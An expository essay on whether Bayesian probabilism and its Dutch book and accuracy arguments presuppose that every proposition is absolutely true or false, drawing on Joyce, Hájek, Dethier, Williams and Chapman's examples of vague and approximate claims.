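# Probabilism and absolute truth: what Bayesian coherence requires of evidence and hypotheses

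## What do probabilism and Bayesian updating assume about truth?

Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly a person should believe a claim, and how that degree of belief should change with new evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. Probabilism is the norm that a person's degrees of belief at any one time should obey the axioms of probability. Conditionalization is the norm for how those degrees should change when the person learns something.

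Probabilism and Bayesian updating both assume a set of possible worlds, which are ways things might be, detailed enough to settle every question under discussion. The worlds exclude one another and together cover every possibility. A proposition is what a belief is about, such as that it rained in Oslo yesterday. In the standard theory, each proposition is either true or false in each world, so a Bayesian can treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 percent confident that it rained in Oslo yesterday has a credence of 0.8 in that proposition.

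Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. In *Probability and Propositions*, Chalmers argues against the view that the objects and properties a belief is about determine which proposition is believed. On that view, "Twain is Clemens" expresses the same proposition as "Twain is Twain", yet a rational person can doubt one and be sure of the other. Both sides of this dispute assume that every proposition is either true or false.

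### The axioms and the rule for updating

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933. They apply to a collection of propositions that also contains every "and", "or" and "not" one can build from its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives them in this form, with Ω for the set of all the worlds:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
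2. P(Ω) = 1.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true.

A proposition and its negation cannot both be true, and together they cover every world, so P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. A second version of the axioms assigns probabilities to sentences instead of sets. This version makes the assumption about truth explicit, because its second axiom requires probability 1 for every logical truth of classical logic, in which each sentence is either true or false and never both.

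The word "probabilism" has two meanings. Bradley (2017), in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, uses it as most philosophers do, for the view that a rational agent's credences ought to satisfy the probability axioms. David Chapman, who criticizes probabilism in his online book *Meaningness*, uses it for any outlook that puts probabilistic methods, including decision theory and statistics, at the centre of rationality. Someone may deny that probability is the whole of rationality, as Chapman does, and still think that credences should obey the axioms wherever a person has them. The question of what the axioms assume about truth concerns probabilism in the first sense.

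Conditionalization takes one formula. If a person learns E and nothing else, and the old credence in E was above zero, then the new credence in any hypothesis H should be

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

The expression on the left reads "the probability of H given E". A literary puzzle that Chalmers uses shows the formula at work. In the 1980s someone who signed as Wanda Tinasky sent comic letters to newspapers in northern California, and many readers suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon. In 1998 the English professor Don Foster compared texts and found striking similarities to the writings of an obscure Beat poet, Tom Hawkins. Chalmers supposes, to keep things simple, that Foster had already ruled out everybody except these two men and thought them equally likely. He also supposes that the textual match had probability 0.99 if Hawkins was the author and 0.01 if Pynchon was. That makes four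 kinds of world:

| World | Old credence | After zeroing | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins wrote them, texts match | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| Hawkins wrote them, no match | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Pynchon wrote them, texts match | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Pynchon wrote them, no match | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Foster learns that the texts match. He sets the credence of every world without a match to zero, then divides the remaining credences by their total, 0.5, so that they sum to 1 again. His credence in Hawkins rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The odds between the two remaining worlds stay at 99 to 1, because evidence that is true in both gives no reason to favour either. His credence in the evidence is now 1.

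In practice, people usually reach the same answer by applying Bayes' theorem to a list of hypotheses. They multiply the old credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis, then divide each product by the sum of the products over the whole list. This form of the theorem requires that the hypotheses exclude one another and that the credences in them add up to 1, so anyone who uses it must be certain that exactly one hypothesis on the list is true.

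### Probability as an average of zeros and ones

The axioms have an equivalent form that brings the role of truth out more clearly. Write v(A, w) = 1 if A is true in world w, and v(A, w) = 0 if it is false. Let c(w) be the person's credence in the world w, with no credence below zero and all of them together summing to 1. Then define

P(A) = c(w₁)·v(A, w₁) + c(w₂)·v(A, w₂) + … , with one term for each world.

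A proposition's probability is a weighted average of its truth values across possible worlds. A fair die gives six worlds, each with weight 1/6. The proposition that the die lands even has the truth values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 in these worlds, which average to 1/2.

Williams (2013) states in *Probability and nonclassical logic* that, for a finite number of worlds, the functions that take weighted averages of truth values across worlds are exactly the probability functions. It is easy to check that these averages obey the probability axioms. An average of zeros and ones is never negative. A logical truth has the value 1 in every world, so its average is 1. If A and B cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" in each world is the value of A plus the value of B, so the averages add as well. Conversely, any function that obeys the axioms already assigns a number to each single world, and those numbers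 serve as the weights.

Truth and falsity are not quantities, so nobody can average them without first assigning them numbers. Williams justifies using 1 for truth and 0 for falsity on the grounds that these are the credences an all-knowing agent ought to have in true and false claims. On this view, a numerical truth value is an ideal credence, and an ordinary person's coherent credences are a weighted average of the ideal credences for the various worlds that might be actual. The two best-known defences of probabilism, from sure losses at betting and from accuracy, both rely on this idea.

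Two-valued truth is part of the definition of a classical probability. P(A) and P(not-A) sum to 1 because in each world one of A and not-A has the value 1 and the other has 0, so their values also sum to 1 on average across worlds. If there are worlds in which neither A nor its negation is simply true, this argument no longer establishes the rule.

### Uncertainty is not partial truth

None of this requires anyone to know which propositions are true. The theory lets a person be unsure of everything except logical truths and evidence already learned. In *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes requires every proposition to have an unambiguous meaning and to be either true or false, but he does not require that any feasible investigation could find out which. For example, he believes that Beethoven and Berlioz never met, and he accepts this as a proposition even though nobody is now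 likely to establish it. He also believes that Beethoven's music has "a better sustained quality" than Berlioz's, but he does not accept this as a proposition, at least until someone extends the theory to vaguer claims.

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who did much to found the subjective theory of probability, required more than Jaynes did. He thought of probabilities as betting prices, and a bet must be settled. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti’s notion of event*, reconstruct his requirement: an event is a single case whose outcome neither bettor yet knows, and they must agree beforehand on what would verify or disprove it. By that standard, it is doubtful that even the meeting of Beethoven and Berlioz counts as an event if nobody can obtain evidence that would decide whether it happened. Jaynes and de Finetti thus disagree about whether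 someone must be able to discover the answer, but both require that there be exactly two possible answers.

A credence of 0.7 is different from a claim being 70 percent true, although both attach a number between 0 and 1 to a sentence. In Chapman's running example about a man called Alain, the figure 0.7384261 can mean three things. It can be someone's confidence that Alain is bald, where the sentence is simply true or false. It can be the degree to which "Alain is bald" is true. Or, as a percentage, it can measure how bald Alain is, in a sentence that is itself exactly true. Only the confidence is a credence. Someone who has never met Alain can raise or lower it by going to look, but once they are looking at the top of his head they have nothing left to find out, because, as Chapman writes in Meaningness, "the issue is that he's not altogether bald."

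Probabilities and degrees of truth also combine differently. *Fuzzy logic and probability* (Hájek, Godo and Esteva, 2013) compares probability with fuzzy logic, a family of systems in which truth comes in degrees. In fuzzy logic, the degree of truth of a compound sentence can depend only on the degrees of its parts. In one system the paper describes, the negation of a sentence with value x has the value 1 − x, and a conjunction takes the lower of its two parts' values. If "Alain is bald" is true to degree 0.7, then "Alain is not bald" has the value 0.3, and so does "Alain is bald and not bald". A value of 0.3 for that last sentence is tolerable as a description of a partly bald man, but as a credence it would break the probability axioms, which give a contradiction the probability 0.

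Probabilities do not combine by any such rule, because the probabilities of two statements do not determine the probability of their conjunction. When a fair coin is tossed once, "heads" and "tails" each have probability 1/2, and their conjunction has probability 0. The conjunction of "heads" with itself has probability 1/2. In *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, Dubois and Prade trace a long quarrel over many-valued logic in artificial intelligence to people who confused degrees of belief with degrees of truth.

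### How a claim can fall short of absolute truth

A claim is absolutely true if it is true without qualification, in all circumstances and for all purposes. A claim can fall short of this standard in several ways and still be worth making.

Vagueness is the case philosophers discuss most. Williams describes a colour swatch, Patchy, on the borderline between red and orange. Better light will not settle whether Patchy is red. The probability axioms still require a credence of 1 in "either Patchy is red or Patchy is not red", but someone who thinks there is no fact of the matter may well hesitate to be certain of that.

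Approximation differs from vagueness and doubt, because an approximate claim may have a precise meaning and a known error. "The train takes two hours" is false if the train takes an hour and fifty-seven minutes, and a passenger with a watch can know the error to the minute. Romero (2026) insists on this distinction in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, where a precise claim can agree only approximately with measurement, and its degree of truth then depends on the size of the gap.

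Whether a statement is true can also depend on context. Chapman imagines someone who looks for water in a refrigerator and finds only an eggplant. The eggplant's cells contain water, so the refrigerator contains water in one sense, but not in the sense that matters to someone who is thirsty.

Other claims are true only under a condition that speakers often leave out. Milk keeps for a week if it stays cold, but on a warm counter the claim is wrong rather than slightly inaccurate. Some claims are deliberately false. Street maps idealise the ground as flat, and physicists idealise when they write of point masses and frictionless surfaces. Romero notes that such devices misrepresent some features of a thing on purpose while capturing others accurately. A map may be excellent for finding a street and useless for judging how steep it is, so a single figure for the map's error would leave out what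 a user needs to know.

These two ways of being roughly true support different inferences. Suppose "all ravens are black" is roughly true, and Huginn is a raven. If every raven is a very dark grey, then "Huginn is black" is roughly true as well. But if a few ravens are magenta and the rest are black, "Huginn is black" might be entirely false, as Chapman points out.

### Where the assumption can fail

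Chapman objects that probabilism requires every statement to be absolutely true or absolutely false, and that very few statements are either, outside mathematics and perhaps fundamental physics. The writer Richard Ngo similarly argues that Bayesian reasoning fits the special case in which someone already has all the relevant hypotheses, exactly one of them is exactly true, and the rest are equally false.

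The assumption can fail in the language, in the evidence or in the hypotheses, and all three failures can occur in Foster's problem. It may fail in the language because "The texts are strikingly similar" has borderline cases, and so may not divide the worlds cleanly into those where it is true and those where it is false. If it doesn't, there is no set of worlds for the axioms to assign a probability to.

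Conditionalization gives credence 0 to every world in which the evidence is false, and later conditionalization cannot raise that credence because it only rescales it. If Foster misread the letters and the texts do not match, he has given credence 0 to the actual world and cannot correct this by conditionalizing on more evidence.

Foster's credences in his two hypotheses, that Hawkins wrote the letters and that Pynchon did, sum to 1 whoever the author was. If a third person wrote them, Foster has put 0.99 on one false hypothesis and 0.01 on the other, and the arithmetic doesn't reveal the mistake. Foster would be in this position by accident, but a scientist who compares idealised models knows from the start that every model includes something false.

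## Where do the arguments for coherence use truth and falsity?

Someone whose credences break the probability axioms, such as 0.6 that it rained in Oslo yesterday and 0.5 that it did not, need not believe anything false. Defenders of probabilism therefore have to explain what is wrong with such credences. The two best-known explanations are that the person could lose money on bets however the facts turn out, and that some other set of credences would be closer to the truth however the facts turn out. Both explanations rest on theorems whose proofs assume, at particular steps, that every proposition is either true or false.

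### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey introduced the betting argument in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti developed it independently. Suppose a bet on A pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, and a person's credence in A is the price at which they would buy or sell this bet. Someone with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A will pay 0.60 for a bet on A and 0.50 for a bet on not-A, a total of 1.10. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the person gets 1 back and loses 0.10 whether or not A is true. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

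"Exactly one" combines two assumptions about truth. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 is sure to lose only if A and not-A cannot both be true. Someone with credences of 0.4 and 0.5 would sell both bets for a total of 0.90, a price they consider fair, but would lose 0.10 if one bet pays out. That loss is certain only if at least one of A and not-A must be true.

The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, goes through the proof for each axiom:

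| Credences that break the axiom | Bets that guarantee a loss | What the loss depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A credence below zero, −n, in N | The person pays someone n to take a bet on N | A bet never returns less than 0 |
| A credence t below 1 in a logical truth T | The person sells a bet on T for t and has to pay out 1 | T is true in every case |
| P and Q exclude each other, and the credence in "P or Q" is higher than the credences in P and Q added together | The person buys a bet on "P or Q" and sells separate bets on P and on Q | "P or Q" is true exactly when one of P and Q is true |

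If t is above 1, or the credence in "P or Q" is too low, the person takes the opposite side of the same bets. The last row can be disputed, because on some theories of vagueness, "Patchy is red or Patchy is orange" is true of a borderline swatch even though neither half is true. The bet on the whole sentence would then pay, while the separate bets would pay nothing.

The argument also needs the converse theorem, that nobody can make a Dutch book against coherent credences. Without it, as Hájek points out, everyone might be exposed to sure losses, whether or not they obeyed the axioms. The converse holds because a probability is an average of truth values. A bet on A with stake s, bought at the price s·P(A), has a net return of s·(v(A, w) − P(A)) in world w. That return averages zero across the worlds. The total return on any finite set of such bets also averages zero, so it cannot be negative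 in every world.

The Dutch book argument treats a person's credence in A as their fair price for a bet that pays 1 if A is true. The usual reason is that a fair bet has an expected gain of zero. If the credence is b and the price is x, the expected gain is b(1 − x) − (1 − b)x, which is zero when x = b. But this calculation gives A's falsity the weight 1 − b. Someone with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A could reply that their weight for A's falsity is 0.5, not 0.4. Their fair price would then be 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545, for a bet on A, and about 0.455 for a bet on not-A. These prices add up to 1, so the sure loss disappears. The premise that credences are prices therefore already contains part of the rule that the argument is meant to establish. In *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, Wroński and Godziszewski specify a class of agents who break the axioms but, they argue, are immune to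 the classical Dutch book.

### Who settles the bets?

A bet pays out when somebody finds out the answer, and even if there is an answer, nobody may ever find it out. A person could be nearly certain, as Jaynes was, that Beethoven and Berlioz never met, and still pay very little for a bet on it. Hájek lists unverifiable claims among the cases in which credences and betting prices differ.

According to Hájek, Brian Weatherson concludes that the logic suited to Dutch books is intuitionistic. In intuitionistic logic, "A or not-A" is not a logical truth, because asserting it requires a proof of A or a proof of not-A. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 that two composers met and 0.5 that they did not, and sells a bet on each claim for a total of 0.90. Each bet pays 1 if its claim is verified. If no evidence ever turns up, the seller keeps the 0.90 and pays nothing. Someone whose credences add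 up to more than 1 can still be exploited, since nobody will verify both claims, but someone whose credences add up to less than 1 may not be.

Ramsey, and later Brian Skyrms, thought of the bookmaker as a device for exposing an inconsistency. A bet on A together with a bet on not-A always returns the same as a guaranteed payment of 1. Someone who values the pair at 1.10 and the guaranteed payment at 1 has put two values on the same thing, which is a fault even if nobody offers them a bet. This reading avoids the complaint that people can refuse to bet, but it still needs the assumption about truth, because the pair equals a guaranteed payment only if exactly one of the bets pays. Someone who suspects that neither will pay can value the pair at 0.90 without inconsistency.

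Other objections don't concern truth values. Two prizes may be worth more together than separately, for instance if neither alone covers a bus fare, so a person's price for both need not equal the sum of their prices for each. Another objection is that losing money is a practical misfortune, not obviously a defect in anyone's beliefs. Hájek cites David Christensen's comparison with Bayesian Thought Police who torture everyone who violates the axioms. Violating them would then be foolish, but not in the sense that matters to a probabilist.

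### The accuracy argument

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, looks for that defect in the accuracy of credences rather than in monetary losses. He treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, and he distinguishes estimating from guessing. If a baseball player gets five hits in the next ten at-bats, guesses of three and nine are equally wrong, but three was the better estimate. A good estimate can even be a number that cannot be exactly right, such as 3.27 hits. A credence of 0.6 also cannot be exactly right, because the truth value is either 0 or 1.

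The usual measure of how far such estimates miss is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. It squares the distance between each credence and the truth value, then adds the squares. (Many writers divide by the number of propositions, which leaves the ranking the same.) Lower scores are better:

| Credences in A and not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
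|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 | 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The coherent credences do better by 0.005 in both cases. The person can work this out without knowing anything about A, so keeping 0.6 and 0.5 means accepting needless error. Credences are accuracy-dominated when some alternative is more accurate than they are in every possible world.

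The change lowers the penalty whether A is true or false. If A is true, the original credences miss their targets by 0.4 and 0.5, and taking 0.05 off each makes both misses 0.45. The total miss is still 0.9, but the sum of squares is lowest when a fixed total is divided equally. If A is false, the misses of 0.6 and 0.5 both become 0.55, which lowers the penalty for the same reason. In both cases, one credence moves towards its target and the other moves away by the same amount, because one target is 1 and the other is 0. If both targets were 1, both credences would move away from them, and the penalty would rise from 0.41 to 0.505.

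Joyce proved the result for every measure of inaccuracy that satisfies six conditions, so that it would not depend on one scoring formula. One condition, called Extensionality, makes the score depend only on the credences and the truth values, so how close a false hypothesis is to the truth makes no difference to the score. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher objected that two of the six conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them.

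Joyce later accepted, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, that some of the original conditions were not well justified, and proved a theorem from weaker ones. The theorem concerns a list of propositions of which, as a matter of logic, exactly one is true. The penalty must be finite, vary continuously with the credences, and fall when credences move closer to the truth. No coherent set of credences may be matched or beaten in every world by a different set. Given these conditions, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set beats it in every world.

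Maher suggested plain distance as a natural alternative to squared distance. Joyce objects with the example of a fair die. A credence of 1/6 in each face is off by 5/6 for the face that comes up and by 1/6 for each of the other five, a total of about 1.67. A credence of 0 in each face is off by 1 for the face that comes up and by nothing for the rest, a total of 1. Under plain distance, the credences of 0 are therefore more accurate in every world, even though they rule out every face. With squared distance the totals are about 0.83 and 1, so the credences of 1/6 are more accurate. This seems a good reason to reject plain distance, though it relies on the judgment that credences of 1/6 are the right ones to have about a fair die.

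### The geometry behind both arguments

An agent's credences in A and not-A can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the credence in A along one axis and the credence in not-A along the other. The world in which A is true is the point (1, 0), because an all-knowing agent there would have those credences. The world in which A is false is the point (0, 1). Coherent credences are weighted averages of these two points, so they form the straight line between them. For three propositions of which exactly one is true, the worlds are three points in space and the coherent credences fill the triangle between them. In general, the coherent credences are the convex hull of the worlds, the smallest shape that contains all of them and has no dents or holes.

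The credences (0.6, 0.5) lie just off the line. The nearest point on the line is (0.55, 0.45), and the segment joining the two points meets the line at a right angle. The old credences, the new credences and either world therefore form a right-angled triangle. Its longest side runs from the old credences to the world, so the new credences are closer to that world. With more propositions the angle may be wider than a right angle, which increases the advantage. The Brier score is the square of the distance from the credences to the world, so the nearest coherent point has a better score than the original credences in every world.

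The same picture also yields the losing bets. Write c for the incoherent credences, c* for the nearest coherent ones and v for the truth values in some world. Let the person bet on each proposition with a stake equal to the difference between c and c*, selling where the difference is negative. The net return is

(c − c*)·(v − c) = (c − c*)·(v − c*) − |c − c*|²,

where the dot means multiplying proposition by proposition and adding the results. The angle at c* is never less than a right angle, so the first term on the right is never positive. The person therefore loses at least |c − c*|² in every world. In the example both stakes are 0.05 and the sure loss is 0.005, which is also the amount by which the new credences improve the Brier score. Stakes twenty times as large give the loss of 0.10 from the original Dutch book.

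Truth values affect this geometry only by determining where the corners are. The reasoning about right angles does not require the corners' coordinates to be zeros and ones, and Williams uses this to extend the theorem to other truth values.

### Arguments without bets or scores

The physicist Richard Cox published a different kind of argument in 1946. He started with numbers that measure how plausible a claim is given some information, and made two main assumptions about them. The first is that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. The second is that the plausibility of not-A depends only on the plausibility of A.

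Cox then used logic to narrow down how the numbers can combine. "(A and B) and C" is equivalent to "A and (B and C)", so the function F that combines plausibilities must satisfy F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)). If F is also smooth and increasing, one can rescale the numbers so that F is multiplication. "Not-not-A" is equivalent to A, so applying the rule for negation twice must give back the original number. With some further equivalences from classical logic, the rule becomes 1 − x after rescaling, and the results are the ordinary laws of probability. Jaynes built his *Probability Theory* on a version of this theorem. An intuitionist can reject the negation step, because in intuitionistic logic A does not follow from not-not-A.

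Representation theorems start from preferences instead. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility with some probability function. One of Ramsey's conditions is that someone who prefers α to β must not prefer β for certain to a gamble that gives α if p is true and β if not-p is true. This is reasonable if p must be either true or false, since the gamble then yields either β or something better. But if p might be neither, the gamble might yield nothing, and a cautious person would have a good reason to take β.

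In his 1954 version of the argument, Leonard Savage describes each act by its outcome in every state of the world, where a state settles everything relevant to the choice. Under his sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event fails to occur, a person should compare them only by their outcomes when it does occur. Applying this principle requires sorting every state into those where the event occurs and those where it does not, so "Patchy is red" would have to pick out a sharply bounded set of states.

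### Hájek's mirror images

In *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?*, Hájek contends that the standard arguments are all invalid in their usual form, because each has a mirror image that supports the opposite conclusion. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 considers 0.60 and 0.50 fair prices for selling as well as for buying. If they sell both bets, they collect 1.10, pay out 1 and gain 0.10 for certain. Nobody with coherent credences can be sure of a gain from bets at exactly their own prices. So if the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain seems to be a reason to be incoherent.

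Hájek repairs the argument by considering every bet a person would accept, including bets at better than fair prices. A coherent person with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would buy the two bets for 0.50 and 0.30, and would be certain to gain 0.20. Sure gains are therefore available to everyone, while only incoherent people would accept a sure loss. This restores the asymmetry, but the proof that coherent people never accept a sure loss averages the bets' returns over worlds, so it needs the same assumption about truth as before.

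The accuracy argument has a similar gap. Showing that every incoherent set of credences is dominated does not show that the coherent ones escape, and Joyce admits that his original paper did not defend this second claim adequately. For the Brier score the gap is easy to close. If a coherent person with credence b in A considers changing it to x, the expected penalty for that proposition is

b(1 − x)² + (1 − b)x² = (x − b)² + b(1 − b),

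which is lowest when x = b. Any set of credences that did better in every world would also do better on average, and none does. For other measures Joyce makes it a condition that coherent credences are never dominated. He argues that a person could learn that the objective chances match any given coherent credences, and that no acceptable score should rule out credences which fit the known chances.

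### Which worlds count?

Both arguments promise a result that holds in every world, so it matters which worlds are on the list. Dethier, in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, asks what happens if the list includes a world in which a contradiction is true. ("Alethic" means concerned with truth.) In the example, a world where A and not-A are both true adds a corner at (1, 1). The convex hull is now a triangle, and it contains the supposedly irrational credences:

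(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5·(1, 0) + 0.4·(0, 1) + 0.1·(1, 1).

Moving to (0.55, 0.45) would still help in the two ordinary worlds, but it would do harm in the new one.

Dethier thinks that too much would follow from the natural reply that nobody needs to worry about their accuracy in such a world because contradictions cannot be true. Many philosophers hold that "all whales are mammals" is also necessarily true, although people had to discover it by investigation. If the list leaves out worlds where contradictions are true because those worlds are impossible, it should leave out worlds with non-mammalian whales for the same reason. The sentence about whales would then have the value 1 in every remaining world, so a credence of 0.9 in it would always be less accurate than a credence of 1. Even someone who had never learned anything about whale anatomy would be irrational to have any doubt about it.

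Hájek raises the same difficulty for betting. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, so a bet that they are different bodies is bound to lose. It may still be a reasonable bet for somebody who has not heard that they are the same body.

Dethier concludes that a defender of probabilism must appeal to evidence as well as truth. The defender could hold, for instance, that a person's evidence rules out all the worlds that are inconsistent with it in classical logic, and no others. Even a person with no evidence would then rule out contradictions, and the proof would work. But the defender would be assuming that rational people never doubt classical logic, which is part of what they set out to prove. Dethier also doubts the principle itself, and thinks it can be rational to give some contradictions a credence above zero. Williams, Richard Pettigrew and Sinan Dogramaci have each proposed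 weaker forms of probabilism instead. In Pettigrew's, the list contains the worlds the person has not yet ruled out.

Williams argues in *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief* that Joyce's argument plausibly explains why consistency is worth having, by appealing to the value of being close to the truth. That explanation still seems sound for someone who already accepts that the possible worlds are classical. It will not persuade someone who doubts classical logic, because the choice of worlds determines which credences are coherent before anyone calculates a score.

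### Paying out on a borderline claim

A list of worlds is not enough for a bet or a score. There must also be a fixed truth value for each claim in each world, and a rule that turns this value into a payment or a penalty. For ordinary claims the rule is so obvious that few people think to state it. Suppose, however, that a person pays 0.60 for a bet that Patchy is red and 0.50 for a bet that it is not, and everyone agrees that Patchy is a borderline case. What happens to the 1.10 depends on what the bettors agreed:

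| Rule for borderline cases | Returned to the person | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bet pays | 0 | −1.10 |
| Each bet pays half | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Both bets are off and the money goes back | 1.10 | 0 |
| Both bets pay in full | 2.00 | +0.90 |

If each bet pays half, the two returns still add up to 1 and the original argument works unchanged. If the bets are refunded instead, the person is certain to lose only if Patchy is certain not to be a borderline case. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński, in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, doubt that the usual notions of a bet and a Dutch book are much use outside classical logic, and propose new ways to understand Dutch books there.

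The Brier score raises the same question, because calculating the penalty for a credence of 0.6 that Patchy is red requires a number to compare the credence with. Bettors and forecasters can avoid the problem by choosing a claim with sharper boundaries, such as that the light Patchy reflects has a dominant wavelength above 620 nanometres.

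## Can roughly true claims be restated as exactly true ones?

Bettors who replace "Patchy is red" with a claim about wavelengths are relying on a common defence of two-valued truth. The probability axioms apply to propositions, which sentences only express. Defenders therefore attribute any imprecision in "Patchy is red" to its wording. They say there is a similar but exact proposition that is either true or false, and that people can have credences in that proposition instead.

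David Chapman thinks this works in some cases but not in general. In Meaningness he describes four ways of turning a roughly true claim into an exactly true one:

| Strategy | Roughly true claim | Proposed exact claim |
|---|---|---|
| Define the terms exactly | Eggplants are fruits | Eggplants are fruits in the botanical sense |
| Reread "mostly true" as "highly probable" | All ravens are black | The probability that a raven is black is high |
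| Put a number on the property | Alain is bald | Alain is 73.84261% bald |
| Put a number on truth | Alain is bald | "Alain is bald" is true to degree 0.7384261 |

### Exact definitions

It is more or less true that cottage cheese is white. One might try to restate this as an exactly true claim, that cottage cheese is more or less white. Chapman replies that nobody knows what follows from "more or less white". The restated claim isn't exactly true either, because cottage cheese with blue food colouring is still more or less cottage cheese. So anyone who wants an exactly true claim has to specify which substances count as cottage cheese and which ways of reflecting light count as white.

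A botanist can make "Eggplants are fruits" more precise by defining a fruit as a seed-bearing structure that is part of a flowering plant, but this definition has borderline cases. In Meaningness, Chapman asks whether a seedless banana is a fruit, and whether an eggplant is still part of a plant after someone picks it. A definition of "part" would have borderline cases too, and in practice nobody reaches a definition without them. Chapman attributes this more to the world than to language, because an eggplant rots into mush gradually, leaving no sharp boundary for a more precise word to mark.

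Chapman's evidence against the possibility of exact definitions is more than a century of unsuccessful attempts, and the fact that geneticists do good work without an exact definition of "gene". He doesn't claim that this is a proof. A defender could answer that a definition only has to settle the cases that come up, and a greengrocer never has to classify a half-rotten eggplant for a botanist. That seems right for a single conversation or bet, but the axioms require each proposition to have a truth value in every world the person considers possible, including worlds that contain cases nobody has thought about.

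### Probability in place of "mostly"

Restating "mostly true" as "highly probable" works well for claims that have exceptions. If 99 percent of ravens are black and 1 percent are magenta, a person who knows only that Huginn is a raven can reasonably have a credence of 0.99 that Huginn is black. Chapman accepts this approach when the variation is random and the things are otherwise alike.

His counterexample comes from medicinal chemistry. Chemists avoid molecules with a mass above 500 daltons because most of them are too big to make usable drugs. A chemist with a 550-dalton molecule wants to know whether it is an exception and why, and the overall rate of exceptions doesn't help much to answer that. But a Bayesian can conditionalize on everything else the chemist knows about the molecule, which weakens the objection.

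Borderline cases such as Alain's baldness are a bigger problem, because someone who can see his head has no uncertainty left for a probability to measure.

### Numbers for properties and for truth

A count of Alain's hairs would be exact, but baldness does not depend only on the count. In Meaningness, Chapman imagines Daniel, who has 10,000 hairs mostly at the back of his head, and Erika, who has 8,000 spread evenly. Many people would call Daniel mostly bald and say Erika just has thin hair. Redness also depends on more than one thing. Vermilion differs from a central red mainly in hue and crimson mainly in lightness, so nobody can say which is more truly red without deciding how much each difference counts.

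The exact number also isn't what people originally believed. Chapman can see at a glance that Coldplay's drummer, Will Champion, is nearly bald, but he could not guess the number of hairs on Champion's head to within a factor of ten.

The fourth strategy assigns numbers to truth instead, which requires a rule for combining them. Chapman supposes that "the gboma, a relative of the eggplant, is an eggplant" is about 0.84 true, and that "a baby eggplant is still an eggplant just after you swallow it whole" is about 0.72 true. For the claim that a swallowed baby gboma is an eggplant, taking the lower value gives 0.72 and multiplying gives 0.60, and no fact about gbomas or swallowing favours either answer. This strategy also gives up two-valued truth for ordinary claims, so it replaces the standard theory more than it defends it.

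### Water in the refrigerator

Chapman's refrigerator story comes from the computer scientists Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. In it, someone says there is water in the refrigerator and, when asked where, answers "in the cells of the eggplant". A defender of exact propositions can say that the claim that there is water in the refrigerator is exactly true in the chemical sense of "water" and exactly false in the drinking sense, and that the context shows which sense the questioner meant.

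In Meaningness' *Purpose of meaning*, Chapman varies the story to show that two senses of "water" are not enough. In a biochemistry lab, someone wants to store a reagent that traces of moisture would ruin, so the eggplant is a good reason to answer yes. In another version, two people lost in the desert find an eggplant bush growing in an abandoned refrigerator, and squeezing water from the bush may save them. In a third, someone answers yes because there is some weak lemonade, and whether it will do depends on the other person's thirst and tastes. Chapman concludes in Meaningness' *Clouds and eggplants* that "what counts as water depends on what you want it for."

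The defender can answer the lab and desert examples by accepting a different proposition for each context. In both cases the context picks out a fairly clear claim, for instance that something in the refrigerator gives off moisture. These examples show only that a dictionary could not list all the propositions in advance. The lemonade example is harder to answer, because the questioner may never have thought about lemonade, and then perhaps nothing in the context decides whether it counts.

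The computer scientist John McCarthy (1986), defending formal reasoning against Winograd and Flores in *Winograd's vagueness*, admitted that some of their examples were a problem for existing formal systems. He thought a proper treatment might require "formalized contexts". Hirst (1997) objects that no set of contexts defined beforehand can capture how people use language, because speaker and listener construct the context themselves, with considerable discretion. If Hirst is right, the questioner may decide only after hearing about the lemonade that it counts, in which case any earlier credence was not about a fully settled proposition.

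### An error in metres

In 2024 Richard Ngo published an essay against Bayesian epistemology, arguing among other things that truth comes in degrees. For example, his claim that there is a grocery store 500 metres from his house may be roughly true but strictly false. John Wentworth, who defends a Bayesian view like Jaynes's, replied that the useful question is how far off the claim is. The answer might be 30 metres, which is a distance rather than a degree of truth. A Bayesian can spread credence over the possible distances, and each exact claim about the distance is either true or false.

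Chapman agrees that this works for some claims. Engineers model an amplifier's output voltage as a fixed multiple of the input plus a constant, and they can calculate how large the error might be within a certain range of inputs. But he writes in Meaningness that a stretch of DNA is never a gene "to within an error bound". Wentworth's reply covers claims about quantities, but many loose claims are about categories.

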